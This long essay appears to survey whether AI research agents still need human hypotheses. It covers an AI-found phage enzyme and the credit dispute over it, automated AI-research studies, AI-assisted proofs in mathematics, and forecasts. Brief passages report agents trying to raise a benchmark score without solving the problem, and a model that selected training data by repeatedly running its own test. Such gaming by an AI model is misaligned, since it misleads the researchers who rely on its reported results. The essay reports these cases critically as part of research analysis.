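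Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that when a phage carrying the system infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produce a set of separate short RNA molecules, which makes it less likely that the repeats are meaningless. The finding suggests that the RNAs might guide the enzyme, as similar RNAs do in CRISPR, but the team has not tested that hypothesis or shown that the enzyme is active.

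Anthropic states that its scientists' part "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report describes a larger human role. The search ran without human intervention, but in the analysis that followed, the authors gave directions and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the discovery mostly, though not entirely, Claude's. Somebody also presumably chose ART from the 20 reports for laboratory testing. It is hard to tell how good the agents' research taste was without knowing what became of the other 19.

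### Whether finding a pattern is a discovery

Several biologists objected that Anthropic had announced a discovery before making one. One of them argued, in a widely shared post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the objection.

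Japanese researchers reported the CRISPR repeats in 1987. In 2005, several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested a defence system. Experiments confirmed the defence in 2007, and in 2012 scientists showed that they could program it to cut DNA of their choice. Each of those later steps needed a new hypothesis and a way to test it. Research on ART is only at the stage CRISPR research had reached in 1987, with some evidence that ART's repeats do something.

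The same history shows why the first step matters, since someone had to notice the repeats before anyone could explain them. The search was also far beyond what a person could do by reading. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems excel at "grunt work" if experts direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the report's six authors. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the work intriguing and worth following up.

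If agents can find unexplained patterns in hours, biologists will soon have far more patterns than they can study. Hypotheses about what the patterns do, and good judgment about which to study first, would then become more valuable. People may be better at both for a while, but Robin has already proposed an explanation for a result and a way to investigate it, so AI can do some of this work too.

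### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first came across them in 2022, in phages with unusually large genomes, and the team called them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything.

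The team also regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, which involved sharing unpublished findings with it. According to Recul, Mestre's private Claude account held unpublished doctoral work on the enzymes, including dissertation drafts. Mestre said Anthropic may have used the material to train later models. He does not accuse the company of taking his work deliberately, and accepts that he cannot prove it used the work.

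Anthropic denied this and said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Despite the denial, Mestre has stopped using Claude.

Outsiders cannot yet settle the matter, because other scientists cannot check how closely Mestre's unpublished work matches ART, and only Anthropic knows exactly what went into Claude's training. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems, and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar one.

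The search transcripts offer some evidence in Anthropic's favour. Yoon and colleagues report that the agent identified the system by examining the DNA directly, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model with such signals could detect the repeats even if its training data didn't describe them. But the agent also had to decide that this row of repeats was worth reporting, and something in its training could have influenced that decision without leaving a trace in the transcript.

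Anthropic could look for Mestre's sequences and terms in the training data. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared anything. If that model flagged the same repeats, his conversations could not have been necessary for the discovery. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be less capable.

If Claude found the repeats without any help from Mestre's unpublished work, his team may deserve the credit for finding them first, but the AI did not need the team's idea. If the work did help, the AI relied on a human idea while appearing to work alone. The first possibility would suggest that AI will need people for less time, and the second that it will need them for longer, but outsiders cannot tell which one happened.

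### Human input that nobody recorded

A dispute over credit similar to Mestre's has arisen in mathematics, over the equations of fluid flow. Mestre's case is unusual because he knew what he had shared. Researchers now discuss half-formed ideas with language models every day. If some of these ideas reach later models, an AI could repeat one years afterwards, and in most cases neither its users nor its developers would recognise it.

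Human input can also go unrecorded in more ordinary ways. A scientist may word a question so that it hints at the answer, as Penadés and Costa may have done unintentionally. Experts may adjust an agent's instructions until it works, or report only the one promising result from a long list. None of this is improper, and scientists seldom record the similar help they give one another. But leaving out the help given to an AI makes the AI look more independent than it is.

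A laboratory that took such a result at face value might dismiss the people whose contributions had gone unrecorded, and the AI's hypotheses might then get worse. The decline could take years to notice, because experiments are slow and the AI could still draw on earlier human ideas.

Better records would make it easier to tell how much an AI had contributed. King and colleagues had Adam describe its work in a formal language, from the overall study down to single measurements, so that anyone could trace a conclusion back to the data. Zitnik and colleagues propose that newer AI systems keep a similar record, linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. To show the AI's contribution, the record would also need to include the full instructions, the hypotheses that people rejected, and why they rejected them.

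Adam's makers could list all the information it had because they had supplied it. Nobody can do that for a language model trained on much of what people have written. The source of its ideas will often remain uncertain even when every step of a project is recorded, because the record doesn't cover the model's earlier training.

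## AI systems that run their own AI research

AI research avoids the slow experiments of biology because a computer can often test an idea within hours. A system can therefore test and revise ideas many times in a week. The Stanford search that ran ideas to choose among them followed a fixed routine, whereas newer systems plan their own experiments, and some also write the paper.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

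Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with university researchers to build the first system that covers every stage of producing a machine-learning paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a version that could write hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week by altering programs that people had supplied. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that writes its programs from scratch.

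A person gives the system a broad theme. A language model then proposes ideas, each with a problem, a method and an expected result, and searches the literature to rule out ideas too close to earlier work. The system runs experiments in four stages. It gets a simple version working, tunes the settings, runs the main tests, then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. In each stage, it writes many variants of the code, tries to repair those that crash and builds on those that look best. A language model picks one variant to carry into the next stage. The system then writes up the results. Producing a whole paper takes up to about 15 hours.

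With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Workshops are smaller and have lower standards than the main conference, and this one was about ideas that had unexpectedly failed. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One AI paper proposed a way to help neural networks deal with new combinations of familiar parts, and found that the method didn't help. It scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

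The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each AI paper had the same chance as an average submission, at least one of the three would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). So a single success shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it does so reliably. The team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

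People also chose which papers to submit. The table shows how much material they chose from.

| Subject of the paper | Ideas | Experimental runs | Write-ups | Passed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar parts | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Errors in training labels | 25, shared with the paper above | 6 | 7 | No |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

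According to Yamada and colleagues, the selection depended on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. They argue that selecting only saved money, because the system would have written the same papers anyway. But somebody would still have had to find those papers among the rest. An earlier account of the same experiment, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), gives people a larger role. It states that the team picked ideas partly for their "potential interest" and manuscripts partly for their scientific quality, which takes research taste.

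The team had built an AI reviewer that might have made these choices. Yamada and colleagues report that it predicts a conference's decisions about as accurately as human reviewers do when the measure gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. It would have rejected few good papers, but it would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. By comparison, when another conference had two human committees judge the same papers, one committee accepted only 17% of those that the other had rejected.

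### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Reviewers' opinions matter less when an experiment produces a clear score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had greatly improved on human results for a problem with such a score.

The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to pick the better of two replies to a chat message. The teacher, a small open model that was right more often than chance but made many mistakes, labelled a set of examples. The strong model, which was about eight times as large, learned from those labels. If the strong model just copies its teacher, it learns the mistakes too. A good method uses the strong model's existing knowledge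 to make it more accurate than the labels.

Wen and colleagues measured success by *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (R − W) / (C − W),

where R is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method, W is the weak teacher's accuracy, and C is the ceiling, meaning the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm at all.

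Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the invented example, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents cost about $18,000, including the computing power for their experiments. Each had its own workspace and could freely propose ideas, write code and train models. They shared their findings on a forum and sent their methods' answers to a server that returned the score.

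### The ideas that worked

The three best methods that Wen and colleagues describe all use the strong model's own knowledge to catch the teacher's mistakes.

The first method scored 0.93. It looks inside the strong model for a signal that reverses when the two replies swap places, as a signal for "the first reply is better" should. It compares this signal with the teacher's labels and trains the strong model mainly on examples where the two agree. It then tries small random changes to the model and moves it towards those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on which reply comes first. Finally, it combines the answers of 16 models trained this way.

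The second method, at 0.78, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It corrects the labels using this estimate and the strong model's predictions, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats the process. The third, at 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model groups similar texts.

Wen and colleagues consider the third idea "alien", meaning people would probably not have thought of it. Yet most of the techniques the agents used are familiar. Statisticians have used the loop behind the second method since the 1970s, for instance. The agents were inventive mainly in how they combined these techniques. The researchers could understand the results in much less time than it would have taken to come up with them.

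The agents also succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers might have ruled these out if they had relied on their own research taste. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), suggests that enough cheap experiments could make up for poor taste.

### What the people contributed

People chose the problem because it had a single objective score. They also built the datasets, removed patterns that would have given away the answers, and supplied working code for the older methods. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools to examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others.

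When nine agents worked without the directions, they soon settled on a few similar approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score, which works out to a little below 0.69. Their gain over the human score was up to about three-fifths of the gain made by the agents with directions. The directions may account for the rest, but each condition had only one team of agents, so some of the difference could be luck.

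The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In earlier, smaller tests, Wen and colleagues had them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis. They did better without it, because they could first run a small experiment to check the assumption an idea depended on. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This made progress much slower, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work, as in the Stanford trials, and partly because the ideas were concentrated in a few approaches.

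The agents lacked variety, and a person could supply it in a sentence without having a hypothesis. Claude's own pool of ideas was not varied enough to supply it. But Wen and colleagues do not report asking Claude for a list of vague directions, which would have been a closer test of whether people had to write those directions.

### How well the result holds up

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial judgments, which were much less accurate on code.

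The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released to the public. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. But according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested was the label-correcting one that had scored 0.78. So one good method did not carry over to a much larger model, and the best method has not been tested on that model. Wen and colleagues think they may have used a poor way of extracting the larger model's opinions, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

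The human baseline is a limited comparison because the researchers and the agents had different tasks, though their budgets were similar. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers for a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, their time would cost about $16,800, close to what the agents cost. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents started from the researchers' code and could invent new methods. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test data. Some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem, and the team disqualified the entries it caught.

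The study is good evidence that agents can greatly improve on older methods when they have a score to optimize. It can't show that the agents' ideas were better than new human ones, because nobody asked the two researchers to propose any.

### Agents against new human ideas

In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues did ask people for new ideas. They used agents running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. For each behaviour, a group of agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked for up to two days, repeatedly proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and checking its score.

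A method's score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In all ten cases, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 AI safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for reducing seven of the behaviours. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours, and they had up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented the ideas as written. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, taking 6.4 hours on average.

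Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and revise. The agents also had more attempts, trying about 150 methods for each behaviour while people offered about four. Even if the two sources are equally good, the formula for the best of *n* ideas implies that the best of 150 should be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four only about 1.0. The agents' advantage from trying more methods was probably smaller than this, since many of their methods were similar.

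Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether human ideas complement AI research. In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues required the agents to try a human idea first, then let them change or abandon it. In 30 others, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. In this experiment, experts' ideas had no detectable benefit for agents that could test their own methods.

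All the agents had read published human research, though, and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the team removed the literature survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run is weak evidence. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. An expert's suggestion adds little if the agents would find the same idea in the literature.

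This doesn't contradict the April result. The vague directions in April spread the agents across different approaches, whereas a specific idea gives an agent one place to start. The agents in the follow-up also used a newer model and had a survey of many methods. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

The agents could produce less familiar ideas when they had to. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any method it did not consider novel enough. The judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas, and they scored at least as well as before. In separate simulated conversations, however, one winning method did much better and the other did worse.

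Chen and colleagues also returned to larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. That is more encouraging than the failure on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 had chosen its data by repeatedly running the same test, so 65% may be too high.

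### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents the central question of a different paper that was not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

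The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents soon rejected most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. One author noted that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as its experiments failed. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts for many of the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

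In these two projects, the agents could do the engineering and propose a sensible hypothesis, but they lacked the judgment to tell when a hypothesis had been fairly tested and the ability to think of a better one when it failed. Earlier studies in this field that compared untested ideas could not detect these weaknesses because they assessed only the initial proposals.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for this kind of research.

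Agents still do better on tasks that have a score. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which agents run by the company Prime Intellect beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. In a similar contest, the Stanford search had finished far behind the best human entry.

Companies now use agents for much of their everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

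People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what the agents write, which is a poor measure of who does the thinking because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. The company's figures on human help are more informative. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not separate interventions that supplied a new idea from those that corrected a mistake or clarified the request, so the figure can't show how often its agents needed a human hypothesis.

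## Where the ideas came from in AI mathematics

Mathematics gives AI a better target than a score, because a correct proof settles a question for good and a computer can verify it. In 2026, AI systems helped resolve many of the field's most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. People had posed almost all of these problems, but it is less clear who supplied the ideas that solved them.

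### Posing, proving and checking

A *conjecture*, the mathematical version of a hypothesis, is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Resolving one takes a key idea for a proof or a counterexample, and then a check that the argument holds.

Before anyone could prove that the prime numbers never run out, someone had to conjecture it. Euclid's key idea for the proof was to suppose that a finite list contains every prime, multiply those primes together and add 1. It is then easy to check that the new number's prime factors are missing from the list, because dividing the number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1.

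Modern proofs can be much harder to check. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, and it grew to more than 500 pages as he repaired it. Mathematicians can translate such an argument into a *formal proof*, with steps small enough for a program such as Lean to verify, but this used to be slow and tedious. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Helfgott's proof passed the same kind of check that month.

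Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. This is far less work than reading the proof. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, built the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude over about 41 days. The computer-checkable version runs to 17 million lines, whereas the hypothesis fits in one sentence.

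### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

To measure how much AI had changed the field, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were solved in any year. The recent pace was at least 68 times the earlier average.

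Counting mentions measures a problem's fame without relying on anyone's opinion of it, whereas ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. But mention counts favour old problems, and a conjecture that an AI posed this year could not have collected enough mentions to reach the top 100. The count therefore shows how quickly problems posed by humans are being solved, but not whether AI can pose good ones.

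Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI doesn't depend on them more than people do. If most AI results were counterexamples, they would be weak evidence that AI can find the key idea of a proof, because a computer can sometimes refute a conjecture about all numbers just by searching for a single exception.

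A large batch of results that OpenAI published on 6 October fits this pattern. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. The two figures are not fully independent, since djbinder's list probably includes some of the same results.

Calling something an "AI result" can hide a lot of human work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems whose solutions a program can check, and Epoch AI used to credit AI only if the AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. In August, a team working with AI solved one of these problems, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry. One member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another said that some of the most important decisions "were clearly mathematical judgments" by people.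 Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans.

In September, it added the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. It advises anyone who needs a simple count of human and AI solutions to treat these as AI solutions. That is reasonable for measuring what AI makes possible, but the AI total can then include solutions that depended on human ideas.

### Who supplied the idea in three cases

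| Result | Who posed the problem | Who supplied the key idea | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster way to find minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists | AI, by the authors' account | Read the proof |
| Infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations | Mathematicians | Disputed | Run a proof checker |
| An elliptic curve of rank at least 32 | Number theorists | Noam Elkies, for the search technique | Calculate with the 32 listed solutions |

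A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the set of links with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a method that finds one in expected time proportional to the size of the network, but it relies on random choices. Nobody knew how to match that speed without randomness until November 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

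The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement is strong testimony because researchers build careers on their ideas and have little reason to credit them to an AI. But the AI didn't work from nothing, since people had posed the problem and published decades of work on it.

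Other papers are less specific about where the ideas came from. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* is among the references of *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem. According to its acknowledgement, two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs" and with the writing. A reader can't tell from this whether the models supplied the main idea or a few routine steps.

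The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denied any ties to other research. Awan (2026) recounts in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

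Checking the proof can't show who thought of the method, because the proof is correct either way. Even if nobody at OpenAI saw the unpublished work, a rumour could have helped. Hearing that a leading mathematician expected an approach to succeed would be a good reason to run 10,000 agents on the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. If that happened here, a person's research taste would have contributed to the result, but the proof wouldn't show it.

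In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force. The proof shows they had a productive approach, but not that OpenAI borrowed it, since groups that read the same literature often find the same method. As with Anthropic's enzyme, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

With elliptic curves, the main idea is easier to trace. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form

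y² = x³ + ax + b.

Number theorists look for *rational* solutions, in which x and y are both fractions. Two of these usually yield a third, because the line through them meets the curve again. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of special ones. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and people took 18 years to find one of rank at least 29. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026. Claude beat the old record within days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li then took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32.

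Quanta Magazine reported in November that the AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. It starts from a family of curves that all have many independent solutions and looks for members that happen to have more. Working out the rank of every member would take too long, so searchers use a shortcut. For each prime p, they count the solutions N when only remainders after division by p matter. Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured in the 1960s that if a curve has rank r, multiplying N/p over all primes up to x gives a number that grows roughly like

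(log x)^r.

Curves with unusually high counts are therefore worth a closer look. The result of a successful search is simple to check. *Rank ≥ 32*, an entry in a public table of records, lists 32 solutions for the latest curve. Although one number in the curve's equation has 106 digits, a computer can quickly confirm that the solutions satisfy the equation and are independent.

AI relied on a human idea here, but it needed no further help from Elkies. Anyone can use a published technique for as long as the publication survives. AI's use of existing human ideas is therefore no evidence that it needs people to keep producing new ones.

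The same is true of a case from OpenAI's October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find it in the AI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. The trick was Sauer's, but the AI identified that it would work there. For most of the other results, it is hard to tell how much people helped, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

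### Conjectures posed by machines

Computers have been proposing conjectures for fifty years. In 1976, Douglas Lenat described the Automated Mathematician, a program that started with about a hundred simple concepts and some 250 rules for combining them and judging which results were interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's eighteenth-century conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat had written the rules for what counted as interesting, so the program's choice of what to explore depended largely on his judgment.

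Later programs produced new conjectures. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about how properties of networks are related, and the mathematician Fan Chung proved one in 1988. The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers in Israel described in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π. It calculates huge numbers of candidates and keeps those that match the constant to many decimal places. People have since proved some of its formulas.

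Machine learning has also led people to notice a pattern and work out a conjecture about it themselves. In 2022, researchers were studying why a program could sort elliptic curves by rank so well. They plotted averages over thousands of curves and saw waves, now known as "murmurations", that reminded them of flocks of starlings. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) describes the effort to explain them.

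Clear cases from 2026 are hard to find, even though AI has become much better at proofs. Mathematicians have, however, adopted AI's methods. In May, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. A week later, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the model's technique to refute another major conjecture.

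The shortage of AI conjectures may reflect what companies have asked their models to do. Solving a famous problem brings publicity, and a computer can confirm the solution. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether a conjecture is good, and no computer can confirm it for them. So the shortage is only weak evidence that AI cannot pose good conjectures.

Bad mathematical problems are easy to pose. Tao gives the example of asking for some extremely distant digit of π. Nobody knows the answer, but finding it would probably teach mathematicians nothing. A good problem is neither too easy nor hopeless with known methods, and working on it reveals something about other questions.

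### What cheap checking changes

If an AI solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts tend to fail for similar reasons, so the true figure would be lower. A proof checker can identify a successful attempt without any research taste.

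This makes a low success rate affordable. OpenAI's model resolved 372 of about 4,000 problems, some of them only in part. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as each success, the cost per result including failures was about eleven times higher, or $1,000 to $11,000. That is still little compared with the cost of the months or years a mathematician might spend on an open problem.

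Good problems become more valuable when solutions are easy to produce, and Tao argues that a promising problem is now the "scarce and precious resource". People also have to state a problem exactly before a computer can check an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes in mathematics up to August 2026 were answers to questions from Erdős. Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and the article describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each one for a public list.

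It is now easy to set AI to work on lists of open problems. On Left to Solve, a website with 57,410 of them, anyone can assign an AI agent to a problem and have a proof checker verify the result. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that a link to the problem is often all the help a model should need, and compares a list of open problems to a bullseye painted on a field. Tao worries that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. If they do, AI companies will have fewer human questions to work on and will find out sooner whether their models can pose good ones themselves.

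People can also contribute by understanding what AI has proved. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them to do many new things. He acknowledges that AI could do this too, if people are happy to hand over the job.

### How far this carries over to experimental science

AI's ability to use an idea from one field in another should carry over well from mathematics to science. Sauer's trick turned up in two unrelated problems, and Robin similarly connected a glaucoma drug to a different eye disease. Easy checking also carries over where the evidence already exists. MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* collects open scientific questions of this kind, each with a way to verify an answer. It is starting with a modest number and is meant to grow to thousands.

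Testing most hypotheses requires new evidence, which is hard to get in biology partly because experiments are slow. Experimenters also rely on skills that papers don't fully convey. Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that their intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft". A formal proof, by contrast, contains everything a computer needs to check it.

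A proof also can't show that a theory describes the world. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations allow infinite speeds, but no real fluid can move infinitely fast. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, and they stop being accurate at the scale of molecules. Only measurements can show where that happens.

Finally, experiments produce errors that a proof checker does not. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses and ten are true. If it could prove those ten, a proof checker would accept the proofs and reject any faulty ones. A typical experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, so testing all 1,000 would confirm about eight true hypotheses and 50 false ones. Even if the experiments were free and instant, only about one in seven of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. A second round of experiments on those 58 would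 leave about six true hypotheses and two or three false ones.

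## Forecasts of when human ideas stop helping

Few forecasters have asked when human hypotheses will stop improving on what AI can do alone. The most closely related forecasts are about other events, such as AI making a great discovery, outdoing professionals at office work, or becoming a company's preferred choice over human researchers. A good human idea could still help after any of these. The predicted dates range from early 2027 to the middle of the century, and some forecasters have changed theirs by a year or more within a few months.

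### What two surveys asked

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, this was one of eight tasks on a list that started with everyday emails. Respondents judged when AI could do each task as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it that way.

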